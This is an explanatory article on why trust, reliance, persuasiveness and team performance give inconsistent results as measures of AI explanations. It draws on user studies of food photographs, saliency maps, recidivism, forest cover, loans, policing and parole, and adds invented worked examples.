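# Why trust, persuasiveness and team performance give inconsistent results as measures of AI explanations

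## What studies of AI explanations measure

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced a given output. Most current AI systems learn their rules from data. A large neural network holds millions or billions of numbers, and neither the loan officer who uses it nor the engineer who built it can tell from those numbers why it produced a particular output. Hospitals, banks and courts still use AI systems to inform decisions, and the people affected want to know what those decisions are based on.

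Researchers have developed methods for explaining AI faster than they have agreed on how to evaluate them. Some studies score explanations by computer, while others show them to people and measure whether those people trust the AI more, follow its advice more often or make better decisions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explainable AI involve people, and surveys 97 papers that do. Among the surveyed papers that compared explanations with no explanation or a dummy one, about half found that explanations raised trust, and the other half could not confirm it.

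### One loan decision, explained four ways

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone who earns €32,000 a year, owes €9,000 on credit cards and started a new job eight months ago. A feature attribution scores how much each of these inputs counted towards the output. In this example, the card debt counted heavily against the applicant, the new job counted slightly against them, and the income counted slightly in their favour. LIME and SHAP are two well-known methods for computing these scores. For text and images, designers often show the scores as a heatmap, with the influential words or regions in stronger colour.

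An example-based explanation would show the loan officer a few past applicants with similar figures whom the model also rejected. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as reducing card debt to below €5,000. The other common form is a written reason of a sentence or two, such as that the debt is high for the income and the job is recent. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) report in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that early explanation systems, in the 1970s, mostly gave written reasons.

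All of these are local explanations, which concern one decision. A global explanation describes how the model treats applications in general. Many methods of both kinds run after the model has decided and approximate a complicated calculation with a simple one, so they can misstate it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that such methods can produce conflicting explanations, and that the person reading an explanation cannot verify it.

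### Trust, reliance, persuasiveness and team performance

In these studies, trust means how willing people say they are to depend on the AI. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the task. The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has eight statements, such as "I like using the system for decision making", which people rate from 1 to 5. Other studies use a single statement. The wording also varies a good deal. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items on whether participants trusted the AI to grade injuries correctly and whether an application enhanced their trust in its predictions, as well as a scale of general propensity to trust machines. Scores on that scale would presumably be much the same whatever explanation a person had just seen.

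Reliance is a behavior, measured by how often people follow the AI's advice. In the standard design, participants decide alone, then see the advice and may revise their decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It yields an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, which *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's decision. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust and reliance do not always match. Someone with no alternative may rely on a system they distrust, and Rong and colleagues report a study whose participants said they trusted a model but did not really follow its suggestions.

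Persuasiveness is how far an explanation moves people towards the AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers often compute it from the same agreement rate. Rong and colleagues found that some papers use this rate to measure "observed trust" and others use it as evidence of persuasive power. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation can serve in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They separate persuasiveness from effectiveness, which they define as helping users to make good decisions. They warn that the aims can be incompatible.

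Most studies measure team performance as the accuracy of the decisions a person makes with the AI's help, though a few use time to completion or, in chess, the percentage of games won. Researchers usually hope for complementary performance, where the person and AI together do better than either alone.

An invented example shows how these numbers relate. A loan officer judges 100 applications, each with one right answer. The officer and the AI are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, and they disagree on the other 30. Without an explanation, the officer follows the AI in half of the disagreements. With an explanation, the officer follows it in 80% of them, at the same rate whether the AI is right or wrong.

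| | AI right in 20 of the 30 disagreements | AI right in 10 of the 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, correct decisions | 70 | 80 |
| AI alone, correct decisions | 80 | 70 |
| Final decisions that match the AI's, without and with explanation | 85, then 94 | 85, then 94 |
| Share of the AI's errors that the officer follows | 75%, then 90% | 67%, then 87% |
| Team performance, correct decisions | 75, then 78 | 75, then 72 |

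The explanation raises the officer's switching rate by 0.3 in both columns. Team performance rises by three in one column and falls by three in the other, because the change equals 0.3 times the difference between the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and the number in which it is wrong (10 or −10). In both columns, the explanation succeeds if judged by persuasiveness but does harm if judged by overreliance. The team does not outperform its better member in either column.

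Even the overreliance figures depend on which cases are counted. They include the 10 cases in which the officer and the AI made the same mistake independently. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a newer scheme that counts only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, which excludes such shared mistakes. Under that scheme, the left-hand figures become 50% and 80%.

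### What makes a measure indirect

The numbers in the table do not depend on whether the explanation was true. An explanation that misdescribed the model, or had no content, could have produced the same numbers if it had made the officer give way as often. Trust, reliance, persuasiveness and team performance are indirect measures because each records an effect on a person or a team, and the researcher has to infer from it what the explanation conveyed about the model.

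Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. In perturbation tests, researchers remove or alter inputs in the order of importance the explanation gives and measure how much the output changes. If card debt mattered most, altering it should change the output a lot. In localisation tests, researchers build artificial data whose decisive feature they know in advance, then check how far the explanation overlaps with that feature. Neither kind of test needs participants, but Baer and colleagues note that the two can give conflicting results for the same explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues for keeping faithfulness separate from how convincing an explanation looks, because if the same explanation is attached to a different system, it is just as plausible but may no longer be faithful.

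Forward simulation falls between the two approaches. Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model would reject a loan application, an officer who thinks the applicant deserves the loan should still predict a rejection. The score measures understanding, which Rong and colleagues call the "direct goal" of XAI. Baer and colleagues prefer forward simulation to measures of trust or team performance because understanding comes earlier in the process. It still requires people and a task, so it is more direct than those measures but not fully direct, and its results are also mixed.

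Authors use the word "direct" in different ways. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, call every measure based on effects on people indirect, including tests of understanding. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) refers to "direct evaluation of user satisfaction", and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) says that perhaps the most direct test of a system's performance is whether prospective users will adopt it. The distinction drawn above is closest to the one in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) between explanation-grounded and effects-grounded measures.

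### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard classification of these tests, based on who takes part and what the participants do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of the real task, such as diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, and it is cheaper because lay people can do it. Examples are forward simulation and asking people which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses. It suits kinds of model that tests with people have already validated.

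In this scheme, Doshi-Velez and Kim value the real task because success there is strong evidence that the system does its job. On the simplified task, they want the result to ideally "depend only on the quality of the explanation". But results on the real task also depend on everything else about it, and simplifying the task may remove what made the explanation useful. Most of the evidence on reliance comes from participants without expertise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI instead of building one.

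### From explanation to performance: the assumed chain

Many studies measure trust or performance because researchers expect a good explanation to affect them eventually. *Measures for explainable AI* describes the model behind this expectation, which dates from DARPA's XAI programme of the late 2010s. Instruction gives the user an initial mental model of the system, a working idea of how it behaves, which explanations and experience refine. Better understanding should then lead to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance, meaning that the user relies on the AI when that is warranted and not otherwise.

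The article itself calls the model deficient as psychology, and several links in it are assumptions. One is that an explanation people find satisfying has improved their understanding. People can be satisfied with a piecemeal or mistaken understanding of a system, which Mueller and colleagues connect to the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overrate one's understanding of complicated things. More explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding of it.

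Researchers also can't safely assume that understanding and performance go together. *Measures for explainable AI* cites an older experiment on simulated industrial process control, in which operators could perform well even when their understanding of the process was limited or incorrect. If this can happen, good performance is weak evidence of a good mental model, and the article says researchers should test the assumption. It also questions whether a person who can predict the AI must understand it, which matters for forward simulation, where people are asked to predict the AI's output. On trust and reliance, the article says only that appropriate reliance "presumably" depends on appropriate trust.

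### What a result belongs to

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed imagining a matrix with a row for every real-world task and a column for every explanation method, where each cell holds the performance of that method on that task. A user study fills only part of one cell, because its result also depends on who took part, how accurate the AI was and what the researchers chose to measure. Summaries tend to report the result as a property of the explanation method alone, for example by saying that feature attributions do or don't raise trust. *XAI-Arena* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that studies tend to cover specific methods, tasks or settings, which makes it hard to see how quality varies across them.

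Results that look inconsistent can be so in different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

Two measures in one study can produce different results even when the people, the task and the explanation are the same. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations (why the agent did this rather than that) to full ones, yet the contrastive ones produced higher trust. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. These findings need not conflict, because preference and trust are different things. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as "related but not interchangeable", so none of them should be used alone to judge the quality of an explanation.

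Results on a single measure can differ between application contexts, meaning the task, the users, the AI's accuracy or the stakes. Rong and colleagues describe a driving study in which explanations raised trust in a simulation but not with real-world footage, and another in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. The average of such results can be near zero, as the pooled average effect of explanations is, even when explanations help some people and hinder others. Conflicting findings may both be sound, but neither can be assumed to hold in the other's context.

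Results can differ even between studies of nominally the same context. Rong and colleagues list two studies of explained recommendations that measured satisfaction. Dominguez and colleagues found that explanations increased it, while Millecamp and colleagues found no significant effect. "Recommender system" is a broad label, so the studies may have differed in their items, interface or question wording, or one result may be due to chance. Readers can only tell these possibilities apart if the papers describe their methods in enough detail. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 literature review for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues recommended that XAI researchers report their participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do.

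## Judging fat content in food photographs: the result changes with the question asked

An explanation can look better or worse on the same measure depending on what researchers ask participants to do with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of meals. They questioned the habit in XAI research of testing explanations on a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one, such as predicting what the AI will decide. They also questioned the habit of treating trust and preference as signs that people will decide well.

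The study appeared in early 2020, so its participants probably had less experience with AI than people have now. But the AI was simulated, so the results don't depend on how capable models were at the time.

### Two tasks with the same plates

Each participant saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Buçinca and colleagues designed it to be wrong about 6 of them, so its accuracy was 75%.

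The AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI categorised as similar, and participants had to work out the pattern. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Both kinds could reveal the AI's mistakes. For example, one ingredient list showed that the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and one set of plates showed that it had matched churros with chocolate to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

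In the first experiment, the proxy task, participants predicted the AI's decision. They saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, but not the AI's answer. The researchers recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and analysed data from 183.

In the second experiment, participants made the decision themselves without knowing the true fat content. Of the 102 people analysed, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's answers without explanations, and 65 saw answers with explanations. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations got examples for 12 plates and ingredient lists for the other 12.

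| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: examples | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers, all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

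In the proxy task, where people predicted the AI's decisions, they placed more trust in the AI that gave examples and most preferred it, while people who made their own decisions placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients and most preferred that one. The preference question in the proxy task was hypothetical. Participants chose which AI they would rather interact with if they had to evaluate the fat content of food, which the other group had actually done.

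The other reversal occurred within the decision task. Participants trusted the AI less when it gave examples than when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its errors. When the AI was wrong, they followed its advice 37% of the time with examples and 52% with ingredient lists. The question had only two possible answers, so the rest of their answers were correct. When the AI was right, participants were correct on 78% of plates with examples and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

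Most of this doesn't show in overall accuracy, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the plates. If the AI is right on a share *a* of plates and people's rates stay the same, examples have an advantage of 15 × (1 − *a*) − 3 × *a* percentage points. That is 1.5 points when the AI is 75% accurate. The advantage would reach zero at about 83%, and above that the ingredient lists would do better. The rates would probably change with a more accurate AI, but the calculation shows how a ranking by team performance can depend on the AI's accuracy.

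Both kinds of explanation appeared to help when compared with no explanation. Participants without AI were right on 46% of plates, slightly worse than guessing. Those who saw only the AI's answers were right on 68%, and those who also saw explanations were right on 74%, just below the AI's own 75%. Trust was also higher with explanations (3.56) than without them (3.17). The evidence for the six-point gain in accuracy is weaker than its reported significance suggests, because the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanations. The comparison between examples and ingredients doesn't have this problem, because the researchers compared each person's results with one kind to the same person's results with the other.

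### Did people skip the explanations?

Buçinca and colleagues explain the results by mental effort, which people avoid when they can. Someone predicting the AI's answer has to study the explanation, but someone making a decision about a plate of food can use the AI's answer without reading the explanation. In the proxy task, participants rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). The researchers suspect that people who had to study the explanations preferred the easier examples. People making their own decisions may have skipped the ingredient lists and followed the AI, and may also have thought that an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent.

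This is plausible, but neither online experiment measured how closely participants read the explanations. A simpler possibility is that people trusted the version with examples less because the examples helped them notice more of its mistakes, as explanations are meant to do. Both versions of the AI were equally accurate, so neither deserved more trust than the other.

The researchers also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. They expected these participants to have the same preferences as those in the online decision task, but their preferences matched the proxy task instead. Eight of the 11 preferred examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. In the online decision task, only 37% preferred examples. If the same rate held for people like these 11, eight or more would prefer examples about 2% of the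 time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that talking about the explanations had made people think harder about them. Researchers often use think-aloud sessions to learn how people use a system, but here the method may have changed how people used it. But these participants also differed from the online ones in education and setting, and either difference could have affected the results. The sessions also did not reproduce the finding about errors. Many participants said mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples.

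Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the role of effort more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal and replace it, again with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to decide first, wait or click, and 49% for people without any AI.

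So making people think reduced overreliance but left accuracy over all meals unchanged. Trust was again a misleading measure, because when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and preferred least. The experiment supports the idea that effort matters in real decisions. But it didn't include a prediction task or compare examples with ingredient lists, so it can't show that effort caused the reversals in the first study.

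### What one reversal can show about proxy tasks

The two 2020 experiments differed in more than the question asked. Only participants in the proxy task knew the true fat content, and only those in the decision task saw the AI's answer. The explanations also differed slightly, because those in the decision task included the AI's conclusion. Participants rated their trust after every 12 plates in one experiment and after every four in the other. Any of these differences could have affected trust, whether or not attention also differed.

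Showing the true fat content also made the proxy task a poor test of understanding. A participant who ignored the explanations and assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64%, and when the explanation was wrong they scored about 40%, worse than guessing. The tie between the two kinds of explanation may therefore mean only that the task could not detect a difference between them.

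The two experiments' accuracy results were more similar than the paper's title suggests. Neither experiment found a significant difference between examples and ingredients over all plates. Their results differed on the plates the AI got wrong, and each participant saw only three of those with each kind of explanation. With 65 participants, the gap between 63% and 48% is about 29 answers out of 195. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results, so the difference is probably not due to chance in one sample.

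The experiments measured trust with a single statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." One item can't separate trust in the AI's competence from, say, liking its presentation. But this limitation can't easily explain the reversal, because the wording was the same in both experiments and the direct choices between the two AIs also reversed.

The simulation also limits the findings. It let the researchers give both kinds of explanation the same error rate, which a real model would not have done. But there was no trained model for the explanations to describe, and the errors were misrecognised foods that a careful reader could spot. A real model can make a mistake for reasons its explanation doesn't reveal, and examples might not help then.

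Buçinca and colleagues conclude only that results from proxy tasks "may not predict" results from real ones. One good counterexample supports that claim, but it doesn't show that proxy tasks usually fail. Two explanations can only be ranked in two ways, so even if proxy tasks identified the better one four times out of five, they would still give the wrong ranking in one study out of five. To find out how often proxy tasks mislead, researchers would have to test many explanations with both kinds of task, on more subjects than food.

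### Later tests of the same contrasts

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, also compared predicting an AI's decisions with making one's own. One app judged whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving, and another judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The explanations were either counterfactual (the person would have been over the limit with an empty stomach) or causal (the person was under the limit because of a full stomach). Participants studied 16 of an app's decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases with no AI and no explanations.

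The 177 people who predicted the app's output found counterfactuals more helpful but predicted no better after seeing them. The 173 people who decided for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical made better decisions after seeing counterfactuals. As with the food photographs, a difference appeared in decisions but not in predictions. Preferences did not reverse, however, as the second group also preferred counterfactuals, though not significantly.

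Attention is a less likely cause here, because both groups had to rate every explanation before the test began. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals help more when people reason about their own actions. But the advantage varied by case, with counterfactuals doing better on eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations on six. The study also defined accuracy as agreement with the app. When Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions to make them wrong, neither task showed a difference between the two kinds of explanation.

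*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether examples expose errors outside the food task, using one task with tables of data and one with text. Examples reduced overreliance and led to complementary performance, while explanations that marked important features increased overreliance. Participants often said the feature explanations were easier to use, so preference again did not match performance.

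Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found the opposite effect on errors. In their experiment with 274 people, participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. Several studies have now found a mismatch between what people like and what helps them, but the evidence that examples help is less consistent.

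### Three heatmaps and three kinds of measure

The food study compared people's opinions with their performance. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used opinions, performance and mathematical metrics to evaluate the same explanations. These were saliency maps, which are heatmaps of an image, made with three methods. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, LIME picks out separate segments, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. The study used a real image classifier and analysed data from 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw one kind of map.

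For each of 12 classes of image, participants looked at three maps and estimated how often the classifier was right. They then predicted which of six new images it would classify correctly. Finally, they rated their trust and satisfaction on multi-item scales. The metrics measured faithfulness, complexity, stability under small changes to the image, and how well the map highlighted the object.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
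|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about new images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it scored best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the maps. Grad-CAM helped people most in estimating accuracy. It also helped them make better predictions about new images than LIME did, but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics. A developer who reported only one kind of measure could have defended the conclusion that no map was better, that Grad-CAM was best, or that Guided Backpropagation was best.

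Finding no difference in trust does not prove that trust was equal. The margins of error on trust in the classifier reached almost 0.4 points in either direction, while the differences that Buçinca and colleagues found were only 0.15 and 0.24. Participants in the Buçinca study also saw both kinds of explanation, which makes small differences easier to detect. The form of the question may matter too. Kares and colleagues note that an earlier study, which asked people to rank the maps, found a preference for Grad-CAM over LIME.

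Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how it was displayed. Its colours lay over the original photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation not at all, although the original always appeared above the map. Baer and colleagues note that such methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so comparing them can't show which property helped. None of the maps helped much compared with guessing, which would have produced 50% wrong predictions.

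Kares and colleagues also tested whether better scores on the metrics went with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Twelve of the 21 tests found a significant relationship, and in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. This is a reason not to replace user studies with these metrics, but it is weak evidence that good scores lead to worse estimates, because the scores varied across only 12 classes of image and some classes may have been harder to judge than others.

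## Recidivism and forest cover: the same explanations on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) kept the question the same and changed the subject, whereas the food experiments kept the photographs the same and changed the question. People made predictions with an AI's help in two experiments, one about recidivism (committing another crime after an earlier one) and the other about which trees grow in a piece of forest.

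Most people have some idea of why a person might reoffend, but few could guess a tree species from data about the terrain. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of recidivism than of forest cover. This only compares the two subjects, so participants may still have known little about recidivism or had mistaken beliefs about it.

### One procedure for two subjects

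Participants first answered questions about themselves, including how familiar they were with the task and with algorithms, and took a tutorial. They then judged 32 cases, each time making their own prediction, seeing the AI's prediction, and giving a final answer. A control group saw only the AI's prediction, while each of four other groups also saw one kind of explanation. Three kinds appeared in the loan example at the start: counterfactuals, similar past cases (which Wang and Yin call nearest neighbours), and scores for how much each input counted towards one prediction (feature contribution). The fourth, feature importance, shows how much the model depends on each input in general, so it is the same for every case.

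Wang and Yin judged the explanations by three criteria. First, an explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, which they measured after the 32 cases with factual questions about the model and people's ratings of their own understanding. Second, it should make people aware of the model's uncertainty, which varied across the 32 cases, so that they follow its confident predictions more readily. Third, it should help people calibrate their trust, so that they follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. This last criterion concerns behavior, so it is closer to appropriate reliance than to trust as measured by a questionnaire.

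| | Recidivism | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Is spruce/fir the main kind of tree in this area? |
| Participants | 782 | 561 |
| Main result | Feature contribution met more of the criteria than the other explanations. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. | Many of the explanations met none of the criteria. |

On recidivism, feature contribution helped people notice the model's uncertainty and calibrate their trust, according to the summary in *Guided By AI* (2024), a later study of AI-assisted data exploration. The result for counterfactuals is more surprising, because people often use counterfactuals to explain their own decisions, and *Are Explanations Helpful?* describes them as the kind of explanation thought to be most human-like.

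Wang and Yin's 2022 paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, extended the work to three experiments and two types of model, one more complex than the other. Feature contribution still met more of the criteria on the familiar subject, even with the more complex model. So the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the model being simple enough for a short list of scores to describe it well.

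A researcher who ran only the recidivism experiment could have recommended feature contributions, while one who ran only the forest experiment could have concluded that explanations are mostly useless. But counting how many criteria an explanation meets probably exaggerates the contrast. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people in the recidivism experiment and about 112 in the forest one. Suppose an explanation raises some score by 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, on both subjects. A standard test against the control group would detect this about 76% of the time on recidivism and 61% on forests. In about three cases out of ten, the same effect would be detected on recidivism but missed on forests. This could account for some of the failures on forests, but it is unlikely to explain why many of the explanations failed every criterion there.

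### Checking a reason against what one knows

Prior knowledge could produce this difference because people can only check a stated reason against something they already know. Suppose the AI predicts that a 58-year-old will reoffend, and the explanation shows that the prediction rests mostly on a theft at age 19. Many people would find this a weak reason and keep their own answer. Now suppose the AI predicts spruce because the area lies at 2,900 metres and faces north-east. Someone who knows nothing about where spruce grows can't tell whether this is a good reason, so the explanation doesn't help them decide whether to follow the AI.

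An invented example illustrates how much a person's knowledge of the subject matters. An AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The person follows the AI unless its reason looks wrong, in which case they pick the other answer. On a familiar subject, the reason looks wrong in half of the AI's errors and a tenth of its correct predictions. The person fixes 10 errors and spoils 8 correct answers, so they get 82 cases right. On an unfamiliar subject, the reason looks wrong in a fifth of cases, whether or not the AI is right. The person fixes 4 errors and spoils 16 correct answers, so they get 68 right, compared with 80 if they had always followed the AI.

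In general, checking an AI's reasons helps only if they look wrong more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. This threshold is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A lay person may know enough about crime to improve a mediocre model's predictions but still make a good model's predictions worse.

People check whether a reason is plausible, which is different from whether it is faithful to the model. A model may have found a real pattern that strikes people as odd, and an accurate explanation of it would lead them to reject correct predictions. People also rely on beliefs as well as knowledge, and on a subject like crime some of those beliefs are prejudices. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* includes beliefs and rules of thumb, along with experience, in its definition of intuition,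 which it treats as an important factor in when people override an AI.

### One design on three datasets

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) gives evidence of this from large randomised experiments on three datasets. Two of them, COMPAS and ICPSR, were about recidivism. COMPAS became well known after the news organisation ProPublica reported on bias in a risk-scoring tool. With the third, BIOS, participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography, a much easier task than predicting recidivism.

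Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, hoping that people would understand a model better if they could experiment with it. Participants could change an input, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed.

Interactive explanations did not improve performance on any of the three datasets, but they did raise some ratings of how useful the AI's help was. With interactive explanations, participants found help during the task more useful on both recidivism datasets, and the training before the task more useful only on COMPAS. The effect on ratings could therefore differ between datasets even when the subject was the same.

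The researchers also asked participants in the recidivism tasks which features they thought were important. Those with interactive explanations more often named a defendant's age, race or similar details, and less often named the features that ranked highest on a statistical measure. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that the interactive explanations may have reinforced existing biases. They call this part of the study exploratory, but it fits the account above. People could check the AI's reasons against what they already believed about crime, but here those beliefs were false, so they were wrong more often when they disagreed with the AI.

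The study also varied how closely the cases resembled those the AI had learned from. For example, a model trained on older defendants might have to judge younger ones. Models usually do worse on such unfamiliar cases, which should give people more chances to correct them. On recidivism, people agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, and less often with its wrong predictions in particular. In a few conditions the team did slightly better than the AI alone. On biographies, people agreed with the AI less often on familiar cases. Anyone who measured trust by agreement would therefore reach opposite conclusions about unfamiliar cases on the two tasks.

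Liu and colleagues define appropriate trust as the share of cases where a person agrees with a correct prediction or disagrees with a wrong one. When there are only two possible answers, these are the cases the person gets right, so appropriate trust and team performance are the same number. A study that reports an improvement in both has then found only one improvement. Wang and Yin avoid this double counting by reporting overtrust and undertrust separately.

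### Loans and differences between people

If prior knowledge matters, other differences between people might matter too. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect of AI explanations to an interplay of sociotechnical, cognitive and individual factors. It starts from the puzzle that studies of explanations that are contrastive (why this rather than that) and selective (leaving out minor causes) have had inconsistent results, even though researchers widely accept that people like these properties.

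Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. If people skip explanations to save effort, those who enjoy effortful thinking should benefit more from them. In the experiment, 288 participants each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. They had either no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of four explanation styles: examples, features, rules or counterfactuals.

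People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort, although earlier studies of nutrition decisions and music recommendations had found differences. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks become more complex. If so, researchers can't resolve inconsistent results by recording participants' personalities alone, because the effect of personality also depends on the task.

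The explanations also ranked differently than in Wang and Yin's work. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other kinds of AI help. Counterfactual explanations did, although participants found them harder to understand. A bank that chose explanations by asking customers or staff which were clearest would have missed the kind that helped most.

The two studies measured different things, so their findings on counterfactuals don't strictly contradict each other. Wang and Yin asked whether people followed the AI more selectively. In Cau and Spano's loan study, counterfactuals made people rely on the AI more when it was right, which raises accuracy without showing that they had become better at spotting errors. Wang and Yin's participants also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, while Cau and Spano showed it straight away because they wanted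 to test explanations without a step that forces people to think. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is not very strong. Cau and Spano write in the abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy", but in their list of contributions they write only that counterfactuals potentially did.

### Policing and parole

Two recent studies examine different decisions on subjects close to recidivism. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely. It compared text explanations, picture explanations, both together and no explanation, with 180 lay people and 12 retired Dutch police officers. The combined form raised the officers' stated trust but did not lead to better decisions. None of the explanations helped either group trust the system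 appropriately, and participants often showed confirmation bias, favouring information that fit what they already thought.

The rise in trust is tentative because the study had only 12 officers. But the study shows a problem with using trust as a measure on morally charged subjects. Someone may distrust a policing system because they think it keeps sending officers to the same neighbourhoods, whatever their true crime rates. An explanation of one forecast can be clear and faithful without changing that view. A low trust score would then reflect an objection to the whole system rather than the quality of the explanation, a problem that doesn't arise with forest cover.

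Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to grant or deny parole. They chose parole because deciding what to do with a person is different from predicting what that person will do. Their data came from COMPAS, which contains real differences in criminal history between groups. To separate these from participants' own biases, they gave each criminal history to black and white, male and female defendants, and drew names and ages at random. If participants then granted parole more often to one group, differences in criminal history could not be the reason.

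Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group. Decisions made with the charts were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than those people made alone. But much of this reduction may be due to the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. Adding the charts to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally, though it also improved task performance.

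Daish and colleagues produced the charts' bias figures with a random number generator, so any effect the charts had did not come from accurate information about the AI. The charts may simply have reminded people to think about bias. The study also measured success by fairness, which none of Wang and Yin's criteria cover. An explanation could do well on understanding, uncertainty and calibrated trust while people's decisions remained unfair, or the reverse.

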